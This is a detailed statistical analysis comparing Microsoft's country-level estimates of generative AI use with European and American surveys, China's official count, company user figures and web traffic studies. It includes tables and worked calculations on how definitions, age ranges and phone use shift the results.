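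Age and type of place explain differences in use between states, and between counties in Kansas, better than party does. Lichtenberg suggests that adoption follows political lines, since Texas, Utah and Georgia have high use and vote Republican. But Maryland and New Jersey also have high use and vote Democratic, while West Virginia, Mississippi and Montana, all near the bottom, vote Republican. Within Kansas, Joslyn describes the opposite of Lichtenberg's pattern, with high use in university and metropolitan counties that lean Democratic and low use in rural Republican ones.

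The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) provides a partial outside check. It ranked states by use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, per working-age resident, and the top five were the District of Columbia, Utah, California, New York and Virginia. Three of those five are also near the top of Microsoft's list. California and New York rank higher in Anthropic's list than in Microsoft's, perhaps because Anthropic measures the amount of use rather than the number of users, and software developers use Claude heavily.

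### Industries

Misra and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each industry, relating a county's AI user share to that industry's share of local jobs while holding county type, age mix and median household income constant. AI use was higher in counties with a larger share of jobs in professional and technical services, information, health care and finance, and lower in those with a larger share in manufacturing, agriculture, construction and mining.

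The direction of these associations is plausible, since chatbots are more useful for paperwork than for construction work. But the regressions don't control for education, and counties with many consultants or hospital staff also have many graduates. The regressions also don't show whether the people in those industries are the ones using AI. A county with a large teaching hospital often has a university nearby, and the users could be its students.

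The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. For counties with little data, the model moves estimates towards those of neighbouring counties and towards the level typical of their age mix and type. The regressions then treat these estimates as independent observations, even though they are partly based on data from other counties. Misra and colleagues warn against interpreting any of these associations as causal.

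## What household surveys find

Surveys can count people who don't appear in Microsoft's Windows usage data, such as those who use ChatGPT only on a phone. Even in a rich country such as Spain, 99.4% of households have a mobile phone but only 84.5% have a computer or tablet, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), the annual technology survey of the Spanish statistical office. Interviewers can also ask people their age, whether they used AI for work or for themselves, and why they haven't tried it if they haven't.

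Surveys have their own errors. People forget what they did two months ago, and many don't realise that a product they use contains AI. Those who join online panels probably spend more time online than those who don't. The choice of question also affects the result, and three German figures for 2026 suggest how much. Statistisches Bundesamt's *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools* (2026) gives the official figure of 42%, which counts only people who had used generative AI to create something in the previous three months. *Medienstudie 2026* (2026), from the broadcasters ARD and ZDF, puts use at almost 60%, but covers "AI applications" in general. Rhein-Zeitung's *Studien zur KI-Nutzung* (2026) reported that four in five people used generative AI.

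Chance explains very little of such differences. In a random sample of 5,000 people, the margin of error on a share of 50% is only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

### How the European Union asks about AI

The best European source is the EU's annual survey of how people use digital technology. National statistical offices run the survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the results. In 2025 the offices questioned about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 face to face, by phone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026).

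That was the first year the survey included questions about generative AI. Interviewers asked, "Have you used any generative AI tools", gave six examples including ChatGPT and Copilot, and specified use in the last three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos. In *Measuring how people use AI*, a presentation for Eurostat, Attwenger (2024) explained that the designers wanted to measure conscious use and accepted that people might not report AI assistants or AI-powered search. Because EU rules limit the survey to 139 variables, only three questions concern AI: whether people used it, for what purpose, and if not, the main reason. None covers which device people used or how often they used AI. The survey therefore includes phone users but can't show how many there are, so it can't directly test Microsoft's mobile scaling factor.

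In 2025, 33% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share was 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Of the whole population, 25% had used it for private purposes, 15% for work and 9% for formal education, according to Yanatma's Euronews article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others* (2025).

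Among people who hadn't used generative AI, 64% gave lack of need as the main reason, 14% didn't know how to use it, and 9% hadn't known such tools existed. Microsoft attributes low use in the Global South mainly to a lack of electricity, internet access and skills. Most people in Europe have all three, but a majority hadn't used generative AI in early 2025, and most of those non-users saw no need to.

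### Eight countries side by side

Eurostat's figures include people aged 65 to 74, whereas Microsoft's stop at 64. This older group makes up about a seventh of the EU's 16-to-74-year-olds. If 7% of the older group and 33% of all 16-to-74-year-olds use AI, then about 37% of people aged 16 to 64 do, which is 13% higher in relative terms. The table applies this increase to every country. It is probably a little too large for the Nordic countries, where older people seem to use AI more than older people in the EU do on average.

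The last two columns use Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025.

| Country | EU survey, ages 16–74 | EU survey, adjusted to ages 16–64 | Microsoft | Microsoft minus adjusted survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 63% | 46.4% | −17 |
| Denmark | 48% | 54% | 28.7% | −26 |
| Spain | 38% | 43% | 41.8% | −1 |
| France | 37% | 42% | 44.0% | +2 |
| Germany | 32% | 36% | 28.6% | −8 |
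| Poland | 23% | 26% | 28.5% | +3 |
| Italy | 20% | 23% | 27.8% | +5 |
| Romania | 18% | 20% | 16.2% | −4 |

Microsoft's estimates are close to the survey's for France, Spain and Poland, but far too low for Denmark if the survey is even roughly right. The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap. Most countries did their interviews in the second quarter of 2025, and Microsoft's figures for the first half of that year are one to three points lower in seven of these countries. The comparison above has no first-half figure for Romania. The survey also counts anyone who used AI within a three-month period, while Microsoft's shares are probably averages of monthly users. That might explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one of 26.

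The two rankings look similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Both put Norway first and Romania last, and they differ only in the order of Denmark and France. But the correlation overstates the agreement, because Microsoft's figures for Denmark, Germany, Poland and Italy lie within 0.9 points of one another, while the survey's figures for those countries range from 20% to 48%. Changes of less than a point in Microsoft's figures could reverse the order of the four, which would cut the correlation to 0.52.

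Eurostat's survey found that Denmark had the highest share of generative AI users in the EU, so its low share in Microsoft's data may be due to a problem with Microsoft's estimate. The survey also found larger differences between European countries whose shares are surprisingly similar in Microsoft's data. Microsoft put Bulgaria and Finland almost level, but the survey found shares of 23% in Bulgaria and 46% in Finland.

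### Whether blending explains the misses

Microsoft blends its estimates with the global average where few Windows users share data, which would make countries look more alike. Six of the eight differences in the table go in the expected direction. Microsoft's figures are lower than the survey's for Norway, Denmark, Spain and Germany and higher for Poland and Italy, in each case closer to 28% or 29%. The differences for France and Romania go in the opposite direction.

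Blending can move a figure towards the average but never past it. Leaving aside the later adjustments for devices and phones, the average would therefore have to be at least 28.5%, to raise Poland that far, and at most 28.7%, to lower Denmark that far. Suppose it is 28.5%, and w is the weight of Denmark's own data:

28.5 + w × (54 − 28.5) = 28.7

This gives w of about 0.01, so Danish data would make up only 1% of the Danish estimate. That would mean Denmark's opt-in rate is a hundredth of the global average. The same calculation gives a weight of about a half for Norway, which has similar privacy rules, and the French figure shows no sign of blending.

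Such differences between neighbouring countries are hard to believe, so blending is unlikely to explain all of the misses. It could still explain some of them, since countries also differ in how many computers and how much phone traffic they have. The opt-in rates would settle the question, but Microsoft hasn't published them.

### Faster growth in 2026

Eurostat's latest EU-wide results are from 2025, but several countries have released figures for 2026. Norway's figures come from NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026), Finland's from Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), and Latvia's from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026).

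| Country | People covered | 2025 | 2026 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Everyone aged 16–79 | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Finland | Everyone aged 16–89 | 41% | 58% | 17 |
| Spain | Everyone aged 16–74 | 37.9% | 54.8% | 16.9 |
| Germany | Everyone aged 16–74 | 32% | 42% | 10 |
| Latvia | Internet users only | 35.1% | 58.2% | 23.1 |

The Finnish figure for 2025 is five points lower than the one Eurostat published, because it includes people up to the age of 89.

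Microsoft measured much slower growth than the survey did. Its share for Norway rose from 45.3% in the first half of 2025 to 49.4% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 9%, while the survey share rose by 28%. For Germany, Microsoft's share grew by about 17% up to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31% in the survey. In these two countries, at least, Microsoft's trend is also quite inaccurate, although it had seemed more reliable than its level.

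A likely reason is that Microsoft probably misses people who have started using AI on their phones. Private use has grown fastest, which supports this explanation. In Finland, the share of people using AI in their free time almost doubled in a year, to 42%. Private use among Latvian internet users rose from 28.0% to 53.0%, while use for work rose from 15.5% to 24.8%. None of these results shows which device people used, so the explanation remains a guess. The surveys may also exaggerate the growth somewhat, if people have become better at recognising AI in products they already used.

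### Three American surveys

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The share was about a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Microsoft estimated a US share of 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026.

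Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but in 2026 it reported how many "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped should answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so use probably grew more than the two figures suggest.

Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) also found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily. The share was 31% among those aged 18 to 29, 34% from 30 to 49, 19% from 50 to 64, and 7% among older people. Weighting the three younger groups by their approximate size gives about 29% for ages 18 to 64, almost as high as Microsoft's estimate of the share of Americans who used any AI product at least once. The same calculation with the age groups in Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) shows that about 51% of people aged 18 to 64 used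 one particular product, ChatGPT.

The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, covers adults aged 18 to 64, almost the same ages as Microsoft's estimate. Employed people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about use outside work (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). Neither question specifies a period. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% used generative AI, up ten points in a year. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was 28.3%.

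Bick, Blandin and Deming's sample is less dependable than Pew's. It comes from an online panel of about 15 million people that, as they acknowledge in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, is not a random sample of Americans. They set targets for age, sex, education and income, and drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time. The targets make the sample resemble the population in those traits, but neither step can correct for the fact that everyone in it chose to answer surveys online. Still, Pew's results point the same way, and together the two surveys make it likely that Microsoft's American figure is much too low.

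Microsoft probably also ranks the United States too low. It puts the country level with Germany and far behind Spain. Pew's US figure of 49% falls between the official 2026 figures for Germany (42%) and Spain (54.8%), even though Pew includes people over 74, who use AI least.

Gallup, the polling company, surveys employed adults online through its own panel and asks only about AI use at work. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that of 23,717 people surveyed in February 2026, 50% used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. According to Gallup, the figures had risen to 53%, 32% and 16% by August.

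### Ever, this week and at work

The American results range from over half to under a sixth of the people surveyed. The figure for use in the past week comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, as reported by the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks the series.

| Who counts as a user | People covered | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at or outside work | Ages 18–64 | 2025 | 54.6% | Bick and colleagues |
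| Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | Employees | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Ever uses chatbots | All adults | February 2026 | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | Employed adults | Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 40% | Poleg |
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a week | Employees | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
| Uses chatbots daily | All adults | February 2026 | 24% | Pew Research Center |
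| Uses AI at work daily | Employees | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |

Most of the spread comes from occasional users. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month always counts in a monthly measure, but has about a 23% chance of counting in a weekly one and a 3% chance in a daily one. Of every 100 employees in Gallup's August survey, 16 used AI daily, 16 used it a few times a week, and 21 used it less often. A question about the past week would count the first 32 and some of the other 21. The total would match the Real-Time Population Survey's figure of nearly 40% if about a third of the occasional users had used AI that week. That is quite plausible, so the two surveys may agree better than it appears from their headline numbers.

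Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey in which 44% of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that 52% of workers used AI at all, based on a monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The 52% and 18% are close to Gallup's 53% and 16%, but the 44% is 12 points above Gallup's corresponding figure. This is partly because the central bank's weekly figure includes people who use AI once a week, while Gallup's category requires use "a few times a week".

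Figures for use at work also depend on which population is counted. Eurostat's 15% for 2025 is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. Gallup's 53% is a share of employees. Since about six in ten American adults have a job, it corresponds to about 32% of all adults.

Surveys of companies give still lower numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for their jobs. Most firms are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to the large ones where many people work. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer did not buy. The Census Bureau, which runs the survey of firms, asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it extended the question to all business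 functions (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### China's official count

The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes China's official internet statistics, counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Those figures imply a population of 1.41 billion, so the percentage refers to residents of all ages. By the end of June 2026, the number of users had passed 700 million and their share of the population 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Microsoft estimated that 16.4% of working-age people in China, or about 160 million, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026.

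The June figure is an estimate rather than a direct count, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026). Neither report on the figure gives the sample, the period or the question asked, so it is harder to judge than the European and American results.

A separate source makes the order of magnitude believable. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese data company QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026, excluding AI features inside other apps. DeepSeek had 130 million of them, or 13% of China's working-age population. Microsoft's figures give DeepSeek a similar share, 14.6%, based on 16.4% of working-age people in China using generative AI and DeepSeek having 89% of the market. Microsoft may be counting DeepSeek's users fairly well, but its published list doesn't include Doubao, the largest app in QuestMobile's count, with 382 million users.

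Putting the official count into the world figure takes three steps.

1. Microsoft's 17.8% corresponds to about 943 million users among 5.3 billion working-age people. Removing its 160 million Chinese users leaves 783 million in the rest of the world.
2. The official count has to match the first quarter. If it rose steadily from 602 million in December to 700 million in June, it was about 625 million in mid-February.
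3. Children and people over 64 have to come out of the Chinese count. About 69% of China's population is aged 15 to 64. If AI use were equally common at all ages, 69% of users would be in that range. The true proportion is almost certainly higher, because young children and old people use AI less.

The table shows the results for several proportions. The last column uses the latest count of 700 million without adjusting the date.

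| Proportion of Chinese users aged 15–64 | China's AI user share, first quarter | World share, first quarter | World share using the June count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 44% | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 51% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| 90% | 58% | 25.4% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 64% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

A proportion between 80% and 90% seems most reasonable, which would put the world share for the first quarter at 24% or 25% instead of 17.8%. China alone would add 340 to 400 million users. For the second quarter, the June count would raise Microsoft's 18.8% to about 27% if its estimate for China stayed near 16.4%.

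Replacing Microsoft's estimate for China with the official count would lift the Global South from 15.4% to about 24% and shrink its gap with the North from 12 percentage points to about 3. But that comparison would be unfair because it combines an official count for China with Microsoft's lower estimates for countries such as the United States. Raising the American share to the 54.6% found by Bick and colleagues would add about 50 million users in the North and another percentage point to the world figure. A consistent comparison would need surveys with similar questions in every large country, and those don't exist.

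### Surveys that cover only internet users

The largest multi-country survey found far higher numbers. The research company GWI asked more than 240,000 people aged 16 and over in 54 countries about their use of AI tools in the past month, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. All were internet users. On average, 81.2% had used the tools, Monayo reported for the Kenyan site Talk Africa. Kenya came first at 97.5%, followed by the United Arab Emirates at 94.2% and Indonesia at 93.6%. The figure was 71.5% in the United States and 62.8% in the United Kingdom, and Japan was the only country below half, according to Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use*.

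GWI's survey leaves out people who are offline, but that can't explain why its American figure is so high. If 95% of American adults are online, GWI's 71.5% corresponds to about 68% of all adults using AI tools in a single month, compared with the 49% who told Pew that they ever use a chatbot. GWI may count more kinds of AI tools, and its respondents are probably keener on technology than other internet users. Either would make its percentages a poor measure of how many people use chatbots.

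The bias is likely to be larger in poorer countries, where people who answer online surveys differ more from everyone else. That would help explain why the average for 54 countries is higher than the American figure. The survey supports Microsoft's high rank for the United Arab Emirates, but it probably reaches few of the country's labourers, so it doesn't confirm that seven in ten residents use AI.

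### The missing African surveys

For Kenya, Microsoft's figure is 8.7% and GWI's is 97.5%. A survey of generative AI use among a random sample of all adults could help narrow the gap, but none appears to exist for Kenya or Nigeria. Khusoko, a Kenyan business site, reported a Media Council of Kenya survey in which 61% of Kenyans had used "AI-powered media platforms", including the 34% of Kenyans who had used them only occasionally. That term could include a social media feed, so the result is weak evidence of chatbot use.

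The pan-African research network Afrobarometer comes closer in method. Its telephone survey of seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, found that most adults go online frequently, but its published results concern online safety rather than AI use. The finding on internet use still matters for the Kenyan calculation. Misra and colleagues estimate that only about 36% of Kenyans are online, but that share includes children, and Kenya has a very young population. If 60% of working-age Kenyans were online, even a rate of AI use half as high as GWI's would give a share of 29%, more than three times Microsoft's estimate. A phone survey misses people without phones, so 60% may be too high. With 36% online, the result would be about 18%, still twice Microsoft's estimate.

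Microsoft's assumption about phones matters especially in Kenya, where 97.6% of users rely on smartphones, according to official data that Monayo cites. The International Telecommunication Union has found that household surveys rarely include questions about AI. Its expert group recommends adding questions on whether people use AI, how often and for what, and advises countries to test first whether respondents understand them.

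## What company records and web traffic show

At the end of February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter works out to about 940 million people across all AI services.

| Date | Company's count | Microsoft's estimate for all services, ages 15–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 700 million weekly ChatGPT users | 800 to 860 million |
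| October 2025 | 650 million monthly users of Google's Gemini app | 860 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users | 940 million |
| August 2026 | "More than 1 billion people" using ChatGPT | Just under 1 billion (second quarter) |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users of OpenAI's products | – |
| October 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app | – |

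OpenAI published the 700 million figure in *How people are using ChatGPT*, the August figure in *From asking to doing* (2026) and the September figure in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. PPC Land reported both Gemini figures in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

### From accounts to people

If Gemini grew steadily between the two Octobers, it had roughly 760 million monthly users in mid-February 2026. Adding ChatGPT's 900 million gives 1.66 billion, or 31% of the world's working-age population, but this double-counts anyone who used both. The number of separate accounts or people could be anywhere from 900 million, if every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, to 1.66 billion, if none did. The overlap is probably large. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a web traffic study by OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy team, found that people who visit other chatbots almost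 always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude too.

Even a single company's total can count the same person more than once. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* points out that some users keep several accounts under different email addresses. Separate work accounts can't explain much of this double counting, since OpenAI had only about 9 million paying business users in February, 1% of its weekly total. Some users are also too old or too young for Microsoft's age range. In the countries that OECD.AI studied, about 8% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots, which would make that age group roughly one in twenty users.

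A weekly count also leaves out people who use ChatGPT less than once a week, while Microsoft's shares are probably monthly averages. The table below therefore starts with 900 million weekly accounts, removes duplicates, removes another 7% for age, and adds a fifth for people who use ChatGPT monthly but not weekly. The 7% and the fifth are guesses. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the table adds Chinese users separately. The middle column uses Microsoft's figure of 160 million, and the last uses about 530 million, which is the official Chinese count adjusted for date and age.

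| Duplicate accounts | World share with Microsoft's figure for China | World share with the official Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 25.2% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 23.3% |

None of these shares includes people outside China who use only Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI or another rival. Microsoft's 17.8% would be right only if there were no such people, about 22% of ChatGPT's weekly accounts were duplicates, and Microsoft's estimate for China were correct. That combination is very unlikely, so 17.8% still looks too low. A share in the mid-twenties fits the company's records better and is also consistent with the official Chinese survey.

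OpenAI's total has also grown faster than Microsoft's estimate. The total rose by 29% between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, while the estimate rose by 18% over a period at least as long, from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

### The statement that 1.2 billion people had used AI

Taken literally, Microsoft's November 2025 figure of 1.2 billion people is compatible with its 15.1% estimate. About 800 million people aged 15 to 64 would have been active users, and the other 400 million would have stopped using AI, used it too rarely to be counted, or been outside that age range.

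But the literal reading, that the figure covers everyone who had ever used AI, is probably wrong. Microsoft's method measures visits within a period, and Misra and colleagues describe no step that follows people from one period to the next, which a cumulative total would require. The number is also too small. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and China's official survey counted 602 million users of generative AI in December. Few people can be in both counts, because China produced only about 1% of ChatGPT's web traffic in April 2025. Even if a tenth of the ChatGPT accounts were duplicates, the two counts add up to over 1.3 billion people, not including anyone who had stopped using AI.

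More likely, Microsoft applied its 15.1% to people of all ages. It used the 1.2 billion figure to support its claim that AI is the fastest-spreading technology in history. The mistake doesn't weaken that claim, because the number of people who had tried AI was almost certainly higher than that.

### How analysts turn visits into users

Web traffic provides a check that doesn't depend on Windows or on the companies' own counts. The broadest study, the World Bank's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), used data from the analytics company Semrush to analyse visits to the 60 most popular generative AI sites up to mid-2025.

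Semrush observes about 25 billion web addresses a day through panels of internet users, website tracking code and server logs. Its machine-learning system then estimates each site's total visits and unique visitors, and Semrush uses IP addresses to assign them to countries. Liu and colleagues treat monthly unique visitors as users and divide them by the number of internet users in each country. They leave out sites such as Bing, where AI is only one feature.

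They then split ChatGPT traffic into two parts:

visits / internet users = (ChatGPT users / internet users) × (visits / ChatGPT users)

In April 2025, 24.28% of internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, making an average of 8.02 visits each, or 1.95 visits per internet user. Growth in total visits can overstate growth in the number of users. Worldwide, ChatGPT's visits grew by 113% in a year while its users grew by 42%, because the average user also visited more often.

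Semrush mostly tracks websites and only sometimes captures activity inside phone apps. It counted 555 million monthly ChatGPT users in April 2025, whereas ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by that summer, according to OpenAI. For Gemini, Semrush counted 104 million users in May 2025, while Alphabet reported 650 million for the app five months later. Some of those people may have used Gemini only briefly as the assistant on an Android phone, but web data would also miss people who use the app regularly. In China, Semrush also captures little traffic from the search engine Baidu.

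OECD.AI used data from another company, Similarweb, to count visitors to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 37 countries, counting people who used more than one site only once. On average, the share of the population using them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. The number of users more than doubled in Japan, while Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI there rose by only about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's growth figures differed from those in the European surveys in the same way.

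For the last quarter of 2025, OECD.AI put average use at 27%, compared with 30% in Microsoft's data for the same group of countries. The study attributes its lower result to its narrower definition of use, which excludes phone apps. But the 27% is also a share of the whole population, including small children. If people aged 15 to 64 made up 90% of the visitors and 65% of the population, the working-age share would be about 37%, which is higher than Microsoft's figure even without the apps.

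### Comparing countries

The country estimates from OECD.AI and Microsoft have a correlation of 0.78. The World Bank's data show where some of the disagreements are. The World Bank column below covers only ChatGPT and is a share of internet users of all ages.

| Country | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | World Bank, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 39.2% |
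| Ireland | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Denmark | 26.6% | 42.4% |
| Poland | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| Czech Republic | 26.0% | 35.9% |
| Finland | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Bulgaria | 25.4% | 30.0% |

Denmark is again the clearest problem for Microsoft's estimates. Eurostat's survey and Semrush's traffic data use entirely different methods, but both put Danish use far above Microsoft's figure. For Finland and Bulgaria, however, the traffic data support Microsoft's estimates. They show almost equal use in the two countries, whereas Eurostat found twice as many users in Finland as in Bulgaria.

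The United Arab Emirates, which Microsoft ranks first, is missing from the World Bank's list of the 30 economies with the most ChatGPT visits per internet user. Greece is last on the list, with 2.3 visits a month. The list counts visits rather than people, and VPNs could shift some Emirati traffic to other countries. But OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* also gives Singapore and the Netherlands, not the UAE, as examples of small rich countries with the highest shares of ChatGPT users. Neither source therefore shows the high Emirati rank found in GWI's online survey.

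Some very small economies rank near the top of the list, with Luxembourg second, Malta third and Andorra eighth. Liu and colleagues warn that VPNs distort the figures most in small and offshore economies. If 10,000 people elsewhere reached ChatGPT through servers in Andorra, which has about 80,000 internet users, they would add more than 12 percentage points to Andorra's share. The same number of people would add only 0.003 points to the US share. Andorra's share rose from 7.9% to 32.8% in a year, which looks more like a change in the data than in Andorrans' habits.

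Luxembourg also has more than 200,000 workers who commute from neighbouring countries. Their visits from the office count towards Luxembourg, but the denominator includes only residents. Microsoft's list leaves out most economies this small.

Singapore is large enough for VPNs to matter less, but the two traffic companies' estimates still differ. Similarweb's data imply that 36% of its population used chatbots in January 2025, while Semrush's imply that over 70% used ChatGPT in April. Use can't have doubled in three months, so traffic estimates for a single country can evidently be wrong by a factor of two. Any conclusion drawn from one row of the table should therefore be tentative.

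### Rich and poor countries in the traffic data

Liu and colleagues group countries by the World Bank's income classes.

| Income group | Share of ChatGPT visits, April 2025 | Internet users on ChatGPT, April 2024 | Internet users on ChatGPT, April 2025 | Gain in points | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58% | 17.27% | 24.28% | 7.01 | 41% |
| Upper-middle | 23% | 4.21% | 5.80% | 1.59 | 38% |
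| Lower-middle | 19% | 3.92% | 4.67% | 0.75 | 19% |
| Low | 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.68% | 0.42 | 161% |

Middle-income countries thus produced about 42% of visits. A World Bank article on the study's first edition, which had data up to March 2024, put their share at half and called them the "unexpected stars" of generative AI. In Liu and colleagues' newer data, their share was only about 44% in April 2024. Semrush sometimes revises its past figures, so part of the decline from half may come from those revisions.

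The low-income group shows how a poor country can grow faster and still fall further behind. Its share of users grew about four times as fast as that of rich countries, and the ratio between the two fell from 66 to 36. But the gap widened from 17.0 to 23.6 percentage points. A gap in points closes only if the lagging group's relative growth exceeds the leader's by more than the ratio between their shares:

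growth of the lower share > growth of the higher share × (higher share / lower share)

With a ratio of 66, use in low-income countries would have had to grow by about 2,700% in the year to keep the gap from widening. In Microsoft's data, the ratio between North and South is only about 1.8, so the South's percentage growth would have to be about 1.8 times the North's to keep the gap from widening.

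Liu and colleagues conclude that high-income countries are "pulling decisively ahead". For middle-income countries, where most of the world lives, that conclusion depends partly on measuring ChatGPT users as a share of internet users. The number of ChatGPT users grew by 43% in high-income countries, 42% in upper-middle-income ones and 37% in lower-middle-income ones. These growth rates are similar, as those of the North and South have been in most of Microsoft's readings. The table shows only 19% for lower-middle-income countries because their number of internet users apparently rose by about 15% in one year. Growth that fast seems unlikely, and it may partly reflect revised statistics in a few large countries.

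Liu and colleagues report that GDP per person strongly predicts growth in AI use, but they measure growth in absolute terms, as the logarithm of the number of users added per inhabitant. Countries with twice the GDP per person added about 53% more ChatGPT users per inhabitant, holding internet access and broadband speed constant. Absolute gains tend to be larger wherever use is already high, so relative growth could still have been faster in poor countries. For comparison, the study includes Google, whose growth was less strongly linked to income. This doesn't show that AI is unusual, because the study used relative growth for Google, whose traffic had fallen in some countries.

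Among people who use ChatGPT, those in richer countries do not use it more often. Users in high-income and middle-income countries made about eight visits a month in April 2025, while those in low-income countries made more than twelve. Liu and colleagues suggest that the few users in the poorest countries are unusually motivated, lack alternatives such as tutors or professional advice, or ask questions on behalf of others. The inequality is mainly in who uses AI at all, which is what Microsoft's measure is designed to capture.

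The two sources differ widely on the size of this inequality. Semrush counted more than 320 million ChatGPT users in high-income countries in April 2025. Microsoft's figures imply only about 243 million users of any AI service in the Global North in the first half of the year, although the two groups of countries aren't identical. In poorer countries, Microsoft's figures are higher. Semrush found about 100 million ChatGPT users in all lower-middle-income countries, while Microsoft's estimate implies about 135 million AI users in India alone. Semrush probably misses many people in India who use only the app. But if Microsoft's estimates are too low in rich countries, as the surveys also suggest, the true gap in percentage points could be wider than Microsoft reports.

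The World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which cites Liu and colleagues, reports nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income countries in May 2025. The study by Liu and colleagues gives a ratio of about 23 for April, possibly because the data page gives every country equal weight. The bank doesn't seem to have newer traffic figures, since the replication files for a later World Bank report still use data extracted in June 2025.

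### OpenAI's evidence of catching up

OpenAI's records include the app users whom Semrush misses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of ChatGPT's consumer accounts from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Most of the researchers worked in OpenAI's economics team, and David Deming, one of the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, was a co-author. They also had software classify the subjects of a sample of 1.5 million conversations without anyone reading them, but the findings about countries come from the user counts.

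"How People Use ChatGPT" found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025 and that its use was growing faster in lower-income countries. According to OpenAI's summary, by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. These are relative growth rates, and their ratio closely matches the World Bank's 161% to 41%.

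The two studies agree about the poorest countries, but those countries have very few users. Semrush counted 0.7 million in the entire low-income group, which contributed 0.3% of ChatGPT's new users that year. Their growth barely affects the Global South's average, and a finding about them doesn't show whether India, Indonesia or Brazil is catching up.

More recent data cover more of the world but have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts the adults in each region who sent a message in the seven days before the start of each month, and compares that number with the region's number in July 2023. By that measure, growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Like Microsoft's list of the fastest-growing economies, this measure tends to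 show faster growth in places that started with few users.

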